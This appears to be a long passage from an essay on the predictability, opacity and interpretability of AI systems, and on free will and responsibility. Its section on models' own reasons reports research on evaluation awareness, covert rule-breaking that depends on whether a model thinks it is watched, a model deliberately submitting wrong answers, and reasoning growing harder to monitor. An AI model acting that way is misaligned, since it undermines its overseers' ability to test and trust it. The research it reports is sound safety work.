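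Developers also use scaling laws to forecast the average performance of models they haven't trained yet. These laws describe how the loss falls as a model gets more computing power, data or weights. Suppose three small models trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing have losses of 3.0, 2.8 and 2.64, and that the loss can't fall below 2.0. The part above 2.0 is 1.0, 0.8 and 0.64, so it shrinks by a fifth with each tenfold increase in computing. A model trained with 10,000 units should then have a loss of about 2.41. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss this way from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing.

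But the loss is an average over a huge amount of text, so two models with the same loss may differ in whether they can do a particular task. We can't use a scaling law for loss to predict at what size a model will learn to write a working computer virus.

Sometimes we can predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. An amateur who plays a top chess program can be almost certain of losing but can't predict the program's moves. Anyone who could predict them all would play as well as the program. The Elo formula, however, predicts results from the players' ratings alone, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to an expected score of about 91%. This kind of forecast depends on knowing the system's goal and having seen it succeed against similar opposition, so it doesn't help when the goal is uncertain.

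### Forecasting rare failures

The 3/n limit described earlier for differing answers also applies to failures. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 independent trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A service with ten million requests a day could still have up to about 10,000 failures daily.

The limit applies only to inputs like those in the test. Suppose 1% of real inputs are in a language the tester never tried, and the model fails on all of them. The true failure rate is at least 1%, ten times the limit, even though the tester calculated correctly. The trials must also be independent, so the limit doesn't hold for a test made of 3,000 rewordings of 30 questions.

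Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, got more information from each trial. A prompt that produces a harmless answer in one trial may still have a small probability of producing a harmful one. They estimated this probability for each prompt, often from the token probabilities in a single forward pass, and then looked at how the highest probabilities rise as the number of prompts grows.

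Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 typically has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing the harmful answer, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent shrinks by a third. If the pattern continues, the most dangerous prompt in 10,000 will have a chance of about 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 10^−1.78, or 1.7%. Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in their test set and extended it.

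They tested the method on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts for the worst prompt were less reliable. Across all settings, the average error was a factor of about 50, and 34% of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. A simpler method that extrapolated from all the prompts had larger errors and was too low 72% of the time.

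Accuracy to within a factor of ten is enough to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a thousand. But the method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Attackers who learn from failed attempts violate this assumption, and Jones and colleagues did not simulate such attackers.

A forecast of how often a failure will occur also doesn't show what the failure will look like. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for generating realistic examples of a rare behaviour. None of the earlier training methods it tested beat a simple baseline. The baseline samples answers from the model, keeps those that show the behaviour and trains the model further on them. If the behaviour occurs once in a million answers, the baseline has to sample about a million answers to find each example.

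### Two inferences that fail

We can safely predict a deterministic system's behavior only for inputs that someone has already run or covered with a proof. Suppose a model is deterministic to the last bit and behaves well unless the prompt contains a certain five-token phrase, in which case it deletes the user's files. There are about 3 × 10²³ possible phrases, so a tester who tried a billion per second would need about ten million years to try them all. The tester would learn almost nothing about the phrase from a million perfect results.

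An unpredictable system can still have known limits on what it can do. The logistic map is chaotic, but its value never leaves the range from 0 to 1. With sampling, nobody can predict the toy network's next token without knowing the random numbers, but it will always be "1" or "2".

The same reasoning works for agents. Suppose a shop lets an AI agent grant refunds, and a separate program rejects any refund above €50 and allows no more than 1,000 a day. The shop can't predict which customers will get a refund or how the agent will justify it, but it knows, without understanding how the model works, that refunds can't exceed €50,000 a day. The limit covers only refunds, so the agent could still insult customers or reveal their addresses. The limit also fails if the agent has permission to edit the program that enforces it.

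## Explaining an output when every number is visible

When the toy network gives "1" the higher score after the text "1 2", anyone can follow the calculation through its eight multiplications. A model with 70 billion weights performs roughly 70 billion multiplications for every token it writes. An engineer can print them all, but a person reading one per second would need about 2,200 years to read those for a single token.

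Reading the numbers faster would do little to explain the output. If a bank's neural network rejects a loan application, one line of the printout might be 0.0213 × (−1.7) = −0.0362. Every line is correct, but the applicant wants to know whether she was rejected because of her income, her debts or a typing error. According to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, researchers understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but not why that mathematics results in the behaviour they see. In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford question the broader idea that seeing a system means knowing how it works.

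An explanation leaves out most of the numbers and gives the few facts that made the difference, so we can tell what would have happened without those facts. The short proof earlier that the toy network always scores "1" higher is an explanation of this kind, because it covers every possible input without anyone repeating the multiplications.

### Opaque to whom?

A system is opaque to an observer who can't grasp why it produced an output, even with every number in view. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) also defines opacity relative to an observer. Under its definition, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge, such as the steps someone would have to check to justify the result. A tax program can be opaque to the taxpayer but not to its programmer, and it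 may become opaque to the programmer ten years later.

Humphreys calls the opacity essential if the person, by nature, cannot know all these elements. No human could check every step of a weather simulation, so such simulations are essentially opaque to all of us.

But someone with a perfect memory could know every multiplication in the bank's network and still not know why it rejected the loan. The philosopher Claus Beisbart also considers Humphreys's definition too narrow. He calls a method opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its results arise, which is closer to the applicant's complaint.

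The remedy for opacity depends on its source. In *How the machine 'thinks': Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring: deliberate secrecy, the public's lack of technical training, and the way machine learning works at the scale that makes it useful. A company can end the secrecy by publishing its weights, and a customer without technical training can hire an expert. But even an expert with all the weights may still be unable to explain the answer, because the third source remains.

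Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) distinguishes three kinds of transparency, according to what someone wants to see: the algorithm, its realisation in code, or a particular run on particular hardware and data. The difference shows in the Feynman test described earlier, where most answers gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and a few gave "New York City".

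| Kind of transparency | What someone would know about one of these answers |
|---|---|
| Algorithm | The method by which the trained weights turn a request about Feynman into the name of a place |
| Realisation in code | How the program carries out the arithmetic, including the number format and the way it splits up sums |
| Run | What happened this time, including the size of the batch, the chip and the exact logits |

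Rounding in a particular batch caused one answer to have "New York City" when most have "Queens", so explaining that difference requires knowledge of the run. To explain why none of the answers has "Boston", one needs to know about the algorithm. The developers know the general steps of a forward pass, but these are the same for every question, so they can't explain why this question leads to New York. Creel recommends aiming for whichever kind of transparency is most useful for the task. An engineer looking for the cause of a fault may need only the second and third kinds, which are much easier to get.

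### A network that adds by turning a dial

In one small case, researchers recovered a network's algorithm from its weights. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer trained to add whole numbers modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, except that the clock has 113 hours. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it got only those pairs right, but much later in training it also became accurate on the other pairs. The weights therefore had to contain some general method, but nobody could tell which one by looking at them.

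The network turned out to use trigonometry. It represents each number by the sine and cosine of an angle, like the position of a hand on a dial. On a clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. These add up to 420°, a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the position of 2.

The network has only the sines and cosines, so it combines them with two formulas from school mathematics:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

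sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 270° and 150°, these give 0.5 and 0.866, the cosine and sine of 60°. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The cosine is highest, at 1, when the angle is zero:

| Possible answer | 12 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.5 | 0.866 | 1 | 0.866 | 0.5 | −1 |

On a single dial with 113 positions, the right answer would score only 0.0015 higher than its neighbours. The network widens the gap by using several dials that turn at different speeds, five in the main example. On one of them, each step from one number to the next is 14/113 of a turn. A wrong answer eight places away is then 112/113 of a turn from the right one, which is nearly a full circle, so it still scores 0.998. But on another dial, each step is 35/113 of a turn, which puts the same wrong answer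 almost opposite the right one, with a score of −0.990. Adding the scores from these two dials gives 2 for the right answer and 0.008 for the wrong one.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the calculation. The network performed worse when they removed the components for any one of the five speeds, and slightly better when they removed the components for all other speeds. This is strong evidence that the network uses the method, because a mere resemblance to trigonometry would not predict which deletions would hurt performance.

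The discovery changed neither the weights nor the outputs, but the network, which had been opaque to everyone, was no longer opaque to people who had followed the analysis. Its opacity had therefore depended on how much observers could understand.

The explanation also applies only to that network, not to every network that learns the same task. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that networks with a slightly different design or different starting weights can learn to do the same sums a different way. So if a developer retrains a network, someone may have to explain it again.

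### What if nobody could ever grasp it?

The argument from the addition network seems to depend on the fact that a neat method was eventually found in its weights. Suppose someone replaces all 12,769 answers in the addition table with random numbers and trains a network until it has memorised them. The table almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, by the counting argument given earlier for random sequences. No mathematician will find a neat method in those weights, so the obstacle to explanation seems to lie in the network and not in the observers.

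The opacity depends on both the network and the observer, just as whether a stone is too heavy to lift depends on both its weight and who is lifting it. The memorising network has no short description, which makes it opaque to people because they can keep only a few things in mind at once. This case fits Humphreys's essential opacity, which is also relative to an observer's nature.

So opacity is still a relation between a network and the person trying to understand it, even if no human could ever grasp the explanation. But the argument gives no reason to expect researchers to find a neat method in every network. Addition on a clock has a tidy mathematical structure, whereas a language model has to store facts about many people and places, and any complete description of the model would have to include them. Some individual answers may still have short explanations. If the memorising network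 outputs 41 for the pair (3, 7), it does so because the training table had 41 there.

Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of opacity is new. Eamon Duede argued in *Instruments, Agents, and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the usual grounds for relying on scientific instruments or human experts don't carry over to deep learning. For example, we trust a thermometer partly because physicists know why mercury expands, but no such theory explains why a network's weights give good answers. Those who think the opacity is new can also point out that meteorologists chose the equations in a weather simulation and can defend them, whereas nobody chose the rules in a trained network.

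On Beisbart's account, by contrast, we can compare simulations and neural networks on one scale of difficulty. *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) offers steam engines as a historical precedent. People knew that they worked long before they knew how, and trying to find out led to thermodynamics. The comparison is encouraging but not exact, because the same physics covers every steam engine, while two networks can do the same sums in different ways.

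The opacity does seem to have a new origin, because there is no programmer to ask and no design document to look up. But Nanda and colleagues explained the addition network's rules, which nobody had written, and this is evidence against the idea that a new origin creates a new kind of barrier. How much the opacity matters also depends on how the network is used. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), Duede pointed out that scientists can use an opaque network to find promising ideas if they then justify those ideas independently. A mathematical proof is no less sound because a network suggested the theorem. The loan applicant's case is different because the network's output is the decision.

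### Changing one thing at a time

Nanda and colleagues could learn from their deletions because they knew what had changed between runs. On an ordinary server, a researcher who switches off a hidden unit and gets a different answer can't be sure the unit was the cause, because another user's request may have changed the rounding. If the system is repeatable to the last bit, switching off the unit must have caused the change.

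In the toy network, switching off the first hidden unit after the text "1 2" has no effect, because its output is already zero. After "2 1" its output is 1, and switching it off reduces the lead of token "1" from 3.5 to 1.5. The same unit can therefore matter for one input and not for another. The chosen token stays the same in both cases, so someone who compared only the tokens would miss the unit's contribution.

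Backup units make such tests harder to interpret. If either of two units is enough to put a token ahead, switching off one at a time will suggest that neither matters. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, usually had to change many units before a model got a fact wrong.

Being able to repeat a computation exactly also doesn't stop people from finding patterns that aren't there. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. This happened because the analysis tested many spots without correcting for chance matches. If each test has a 1% false alarm rate, testing 10,000 of a network's units will produce about 100 false alarms.

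Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that the same thing happens with neural networks. Several popular methods, including some that make controlled changes, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks, whose weights are still random. If the seed is saved, such an explanation will be the same every time. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives, and an untrained network is an obvious one. If a method explains random weights just as convincingly, its explanation of the trained network is little evidence of how that network works.

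### How readable single neurons are

Researchers who want to explain a large model have to decide which parts to look at. Anthropic (2023) considered neurons, the hidden units in the model's feed-forward layers, a poor choice because many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

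The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts that seldom occur together. If so, researchers would have to separate the concepts before studying them. To do this, they trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to express the first one's activity using a much larger set of "features", only a few of which are active at a time.

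This worked well on very small models and less well on real ones. According to *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a survey on the blog Astral Codex Ten, different teams got different sets of features from the same model. A feature that seemed to stand for God might also respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

In 2026, several groups returned to studying individual neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's workings as sparsely as an autoencoder's features do. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a much bolder claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped to establish the idea of superposition and now thinks the field misread the evidence for it. In his account, the cat-and-car neuron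 detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that it also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push it the other way.

A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and each direction counts as a "pole". Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Some jobs look unrelated only because of how the neuron developed. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

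GPT-2 XL may be a second case in which a network became less opaque while its weights stayed the same. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. With modern AI tools, Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons.

This case is weaker than that of the addition network, because the definition of "one meaning" may have changed along with the tools. Loosening it would raise the percentage without anyone understanding more. IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns against reading the move from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement. Cammarata says the exact figure depends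 on the thresholds and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Predicting a neuron's behavior is a better test than counting its meanings. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. From a description alone, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. This task was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. Passages that activate a Colorado neuron are easier to tell apart from random text than from passages that activate a Utah neuron. In a harder test, they switched neurons off and replaced their strong outputs with values simulated from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

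Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied what neurons add to a model's output instead of what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still add the same thing in situations that have little in common. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name John both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper.

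Even a full list of neurons with correct descriptions wouldn't explain everything a model does, because neurons can do things together that their separate descriptions don't reveal. In the Hindustan Times article, Nanda gives the deliberately absurd example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks.

But partial explanations are already useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to examine models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the forgetting methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A tester who saw only the models' wrong answers could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

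The large laboratories have also shifted toward more practical interpretability work. Anthropic's team used to aim mainly for a full account of a network's mechanisms. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that it now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding why a model misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. People who have to judge a model today can't count on having a complete explanation, though neither change shows that one is impossible.

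### When a model gives its own reasons

The easiest way to get an explanation is to ask the model for one. But the model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text, and the explanation may not describe the calculation that produced the earlier answer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and other Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the sum, while another works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to one ending in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the result, the model described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1, which explains why the answer is correct but not how the network arrived at it.

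A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, but the working can still omit what caused the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at one of the answers, and picked out the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Since only the hint differed, it was usually the cause of the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

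In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to turn another's internal numbers into a written description, and a third to turn the description back into numbers. The closer the reconstructed numbers are to the originals, the more information the description must have preserved.

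They used this tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, the model learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down, and it had the opportunity to blackmail the engineer. It refused to do so on ethical grounds, and its written reasoning did not mention that this might be a test. But the tool's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, in 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of cases showed signs, detected by the tool, that the model recognised a test. In most of them, the written reasoning hardly ever mentioned a test.

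These descriptions need checking too. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward truth, so a description could contain wrong details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their main cases with other methods.

Written reasoning can still affect the answer, because every token becomes part of the next input. The Decoder describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. When the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the models' reasoning, covert rule-breaking became more common, and when they added such remarks, it became rarer. But a model's answer can also contradict its reasoning. In one case, a model listed all ten correct answers in its reasoning, then submitted only five and deliberately changed two of them to wrong ones.

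As models improve, their written reasoning may become a worse guide to how they produce their outputs. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

A stated reason is therefore best treated as a hypothesis, and on a repeatable system it is often easy to test. If the bank uses a language model and the output gives the applicant's low income as the reason for rejecting her, the bank can raise the income in the application, leave everything else the same and run the model again. If the model still rejects her, low income alone did not decide the outcome. If it approves the loan, her income made a difference, but the bank would have to change her postcode in the same way to find out whether that also counted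 against her.

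## What follows for agency, free will and responsibility

If the bank's model wrongly turns down the loan applicant, an employee may tell her that the system made the decision. It isn't obvious that a system can decide anything, or that the bank would be less responsible if it could. Some people conclude that a system can't really choose because it is programmed or deterministic, while others conclude that it may be free or have a mind because it is unpredictable or opaque.

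### Can a programmed machine originate anything?

In 1843, Ada Lovelace gave the best-known argument that a machine can't create anything new. In notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, she wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could only do what people knew how to order it to do.

Lovelace knew that a computer can tell its programmers things they don't already know, though readers often take her remark to mean the opposite. Someone who orders a calculation has to know the steps but not the result. Lovelace pointed out that astronomers had calculated about 295 quantities describing the moon's motion and agreed exactly on only 101 of them, and she expected the engine to avoid such errors.

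Turing answered a later version of the objection, that a machine can never surprise us. He wrote that machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked out what to expect hastily or not at all. He thought the objection rested on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. He had also written a small program that took one sixteen-digit number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict its output for a new number by studying its earlier outputs.

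But surprise shows only that the observer didn't foresee the result. Someone who multiplies 12,345,679 by 9 on a calculator may be surprised to get 111,111,111, but the calculator hasn't originated anything. Turing expected critics to credit the surprise to the observer's creative mind, and replied that this is equally true when a person or a book surprises us. He was right, but this means surprise is weak evidence of originality in people too.

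Turing's better argument was that nobody can be certain their own original work didn't come from something they were taught. If having outside causes means that a machine originates nothing, then people who have been taught originate nothing either. Turing also proposed building a machine like a child's mind and then educating it, and modern training resembles this more than it resembles programming with Lovelace's punched cards. Nobody programmed the addition network described earlier to use trigonometry, and researchers had to study its weights to find out that it did.

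Lovelace's claim is true of a neural network in the sense that the program, weights and inputs fix the output, but this doesn't show that the network can't produce anything new. The claim is false if it means that the programmers must know the method the network uses.

### Does determinism rule out choice?

Incompatibilists believe that nobody could have free will in a deterministic world. Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, sets out the basic argument, which runs roughly as follows:

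1. Free will requires that more than one course of action is possible for the agent.
2. In a deterministic world, only one course of action is ever possible.
3. So free will and determinism are incompatible.

Compatibilists reject one of the first two steps. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt attacked the first step with examples like this one. A device in a voter's brain will make her vote for party A if she is about to vote for party B. She votes for A without hesitation, so the device does nothing. She couldn't have voted for B, but she still seems responsible for her vote.

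Other compatibilists reinterpret the second step. They take "she could have done otherwise" to mean that she would have done otherwise if she had chosen to. But this implies that someone with a terror of red sweets can take one, since she would if she chose to, even though the terror prevents her from choosing to.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) reports that almost 60% of the professional philosophers in a recent survey called themselves compatibilists. A majority can be wrong, but anyone who argues that a language model can't choose because it is deterministic needs to defend incompatibilism first.

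### Choices at the level of the agent

The philosopher Christian List accepts that free will requires alternatives and argues that a deterministic system can have them. On List's account, a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

- It is an intentional agent, which pursues goals on the basis of something like beliefs and desires.
- It has alternative possibilities to choose from.
- It has causal control, which means that its beliefs, goals and intentions make the difference to what it does.

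Causal control over an action requires that the agent wouldn't have acted without the intention behind it, and that she would act the same way again with the same intention in similar circumstances. A committee member who raises her arm because she intends to vote yes has this control, but a sleepwalker who raises an arm does not.

The second condition seems to conflict with determinism, but List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. The toy generator described earlier can illustrate this. Each of its numbers has exactly one successor, but suppose we describe its state only as "low" (0 to 7) or "high" (8 to 15). Five of the eight low numbers lead to another low number, as 6 leads to 1, and three lead to a high one, as 1 leads to 8. If we know only that the state is low, both continuations are possible.

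List thinks beliefs and goals are coarse descriptions of this kind. Many different states of a brain or computer amount to the same beliefs and goals, and some of these states may lead to one action and some to another. Both actions are then possible for the agent, although each exact state of the brain or computer allows only one.

The generator doesn't choose between low and high, so branching alone can't be enough for free will. List ascribes free will to a system only if we can explain its behaviour clearly better by treating it as an agent that makes choices than we could otherwise. This excludes a thermostat, which we can explain well as a switch that responds to temperature. List also excludes a chess computer, because a fixed rule that leads from each position to the next explains it just as well.

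The chess example is less clear than List suggests. The rule exists, but no human could apply it to a strong program, and a spectator can better predict how the game will end by assuming that the program is trying to win. List concedes in a footnote that we may not have eliminated the idea of choice if we can't state the rule without mentioning the program's goal.

A repeatable server would let an experimenter test causal control, although List doesn't propose this. The experimenter could change the instructions of the shop's refund agent, described earlier, from keeping customers happy to keeping costs down, changing nothing else. If the agent grants exactly the same refunds, that goal isn't making the difference. The experimenter could then hold the goal fixed and vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the other requests in the batch. In the test by Qi and colleagues described earlier,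 changing the batch occasionally changed the model's tool call, so other people's requests helped determine what it did. A system can therefore have causal control over most, but not all, of its actions.

### Could this run have ended differently?

Wright agrees that a system can be deterministic at one level and branch at a higher one, but doubts that this gives us the freedom that matters for blame. To explain what people buy, economists need to assume that they have alternatives, but blaming someone requires a justification, which an explanation of their behaviour doesn't provide. An anthropologist can explain an ancient ritual by the worshippers' beliefs about their gods without showing that the gods exist. In the same way, a successful theory of human behaviour might include people's belief in a deeper kind of freedom even if that belief is false.

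Wright also imagines a deterministic machine that fires atoms at a slit. A red light comes on if an atom passes through, and a green light comes on if it hits the surface around the slit. Tiny differences between the shots make the colour vary. On List's account, the light could have been green even when it was red, because the same visible set-up is compatible with both colours. But if a detector shows that a particular atom is heading straight for the slit, it is hard to insist that this shot could still produce a green light.

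Nobody has such a detector for human decisions, but the operator of a language model can have something very similar. Suppose the refund agent refuses a refund, and the operator has logged the prompt, the settings and the random draws. On a repeatable server, the operator can rerun the request with the same draws a thousand times and get a refusal every time. That run could not have ended any other way, although an agent with the same goals and the same letter from the customer might have granted the refund if the draws had been different.

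List replied to Wright in correspondence that responsibility belongs to the level of agents, so we shouldn't look for it in facts about particles. Wright agrees that we talk about responsibility at that level, but thinks this talk may tacitly require something that determinism rules out. They disagree about what blame requires, so rerunning a network to test whether it is deterministic won't settle the question.

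### Does unpredictability make a system free?

Some writers look for freedom in unpredictability instead. In a paper for the conference volume *Beyond AI* (edited by Romportl, Ircing and colleagues, 2013), Alžběta Krausová and Hananel Hazan define free will partly as the ability to change one's intentions "deliberately and unpredictably". Because software can only compute its random numbers, they propose giving an AI system a quantum random generator so that it can make a completely illogical decision at any time. They expect a system that can deviate from its rules to develop its own understanding.

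The standard reply is the luck objection. Suppose a random quantum event in someone's brain makes her choose tea instead of coffee. *Agential possibilities* (List, 2023) points out that her drink would then be a matter of chance, which would not give her the control that people hope to get from free will.

The same is true of sampling, which adds variety to the agent's decisions without giving it any more control over them. Suppose the toy network's token "1" means "grant the refund" and "2" means "refuse". With the scores from the earlier example, the network grants the refund with seed 7 and refuses it with seed 12. The customer's letter, the weights and the scores are the same both times, so nothing about the case or the agent explains the difference. Using a quantum generator would change only where the random number comes from.

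Robert Kane, a philosopher who thought that free will requires indeterminism, tried to explain how a choice can be a person's own when they are torn between two options. In his example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She is trying both to make herself stop and to make herself go on. Whichever she does, she succeeds in something she was trying to do, for reasons of her own. This makes the choice hers in one sense, but if she stops, it doesn't explain why she stopped when she could equally have gone on.

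*A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities* (Sanchis, 2018) defines an agent as having free will if it can make a predictable choice and then immediately make another at random. In the paper's example, an agent drives when it rains, cycles when the sky is grey and walks when the weather is nice. On a sunny day it first chooses to walk, but something may then trigger a switch, and the agent picks at random between driving, cycling, walking and staying at home.

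A faulty vending machine could meet this definition. It selects cola because the customer pressed the button for cola, but a loose wire occasionally makes it drop a random drink or nothing, which its owner would consider a fault. Sanchis rightly argues that the predictable part keeps the agent coherent, but the random part overrides the agent's reasons at exactly the point where the agent is supposed to become free.

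Randomness is more useful before the choice is made. Sanchis describes a family of models, going back to the American philosopher William James, in which chance may help produce the options but plays no part in choosing between them. A program works this way if it randomly samples ten draft replies and sends the one that scores best on a fixed test. A pseudo-random generator works as well here as a quantum one, so the benefit doesn't depend on true randomness.

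### Unpredictability without chance

A deterministic decision can also be unpredictable if the computation behind it is irreducible. In 2012 the physicist Seth Lloyd used this to explain why people feel free. Lloyd argued that quantum mechanics adds only randomness to decisions, but that even someone who decides by a deterministic process may be unable to know the result before going through it. Lloyd proposed a "Turing test" for free will. Its questions include whether a decider can model its own behaviour and whether it can predict its own decisions. A decider that passes will tend to believe that it has free will, whether or not the world is deterministic. The test therefore identifies who is likely to hold the belief, which could still be mistaken.

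Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, uses a paradox of prediction to argue against "scientific determinism", which would leave no room for free will. Such paradoxes usually involve someone who learns of a prediction and then does the opposite, but a very short program can do that too. If its input is "you will print 1", it prints 2, and otherwise it prints 1. Nobody can give this program a correct prediction of its output, though someone who keeps the prediction to themselves can be right every time. The paradox limits what we can correctly tell a system about its own future, and it applies even to systems that nobody would call free.

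Azadi tries to base agency on unpredictability. Azadi calls an agent autonomous if its internal state doesn't depend only on its immediate surroundings, it generates actions partly from that state, and it can sense and change its environment. The paper's central claim is that for every autonomous agent, some questions about its future behaviour are undecidable.

A thermostat that remembers whether the heating is on seems to meet all three conditions, yet it takes only a minute to check everything it will ever do. Azadi's first theorem avoids this counterexample by also requiring that the agent can pursue arbitrary goals. The proof then uses the goal of simulating a universal computer and assumes that the agent can follow whatever rules this requires, which is most of what it is supposed to prove. A later corollary covers every autonomous system but omits the extra requirement.

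Even if the theorem held, it would show that autonomous systems are unpredictable, which doesn't imply that unpredictable systems are free. Rule 110, the row of zeros and ones described earlier, is as unpredictable as any computer program but has no goals.

Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, explores a stronger kind of unpredictability called "Knightian freedom", in which no one could use physics to calculate even the probabilities of what someone will do. It's an open question whether people have it. A language model on a repeatable server doesn't, because an engineer can find out what it will do by running a copy.

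List rejects the idea that freedom requires unpredictability. For example, he dislikes alcohol and always orders a soft drink at restaurants. His friends can predict this because they know his reasons, but he still chooses the drink. This seems right, and it fits how we judge people. We rely on a friend to keep her promises because we know what she cares about, and we don't think she would be freer if she sometimes broke them for no reason.

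### Does opacity suggest a mind?

List suggests that a system may qualify as an agent if it is so complex that other kinds of explanation become infeasible. This comes close to supporting the idea that a large network could have a mind if nobody can explain what happens inside it.

But the failure of other explanations isn't enough to justify treating a network as an agent; doing so also has to help predict what the network does. The network described earlier, which memorised a table of random sums, has no neat method behind its answers, and treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals doesn't help predict them either.

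Opacity by itself is very weak evidence that a system has a mind. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a system has a mind, that every system with a mind would be opaque, and that 90% of comparable systems without one are opaque too. Learning that the system is opaque should raise their estimate to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.81), or about 11%.

Opacity also doesn't show that a network has no mind. Some critics call language models "stochastic parrots" that only produce statistically fitting words. They can cite the inconsistent answers that models give to different prompts, but they can't read the network to check that it has no beliefs. List cites the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who think that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. An accurate internal map of the world would help a model predict the next token, so training might produce one.

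The best evidence on whether neural networks represent the world has come from studying their internal workings. In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons in language models that track where places are and when events happened. This gives some support to the view that the models represent the world, but it doesn't show that they experience anything. List treats consciousness as a separate question, because a system could in principle have goals and make choices without feeling anything.

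### Do current agents have free will?

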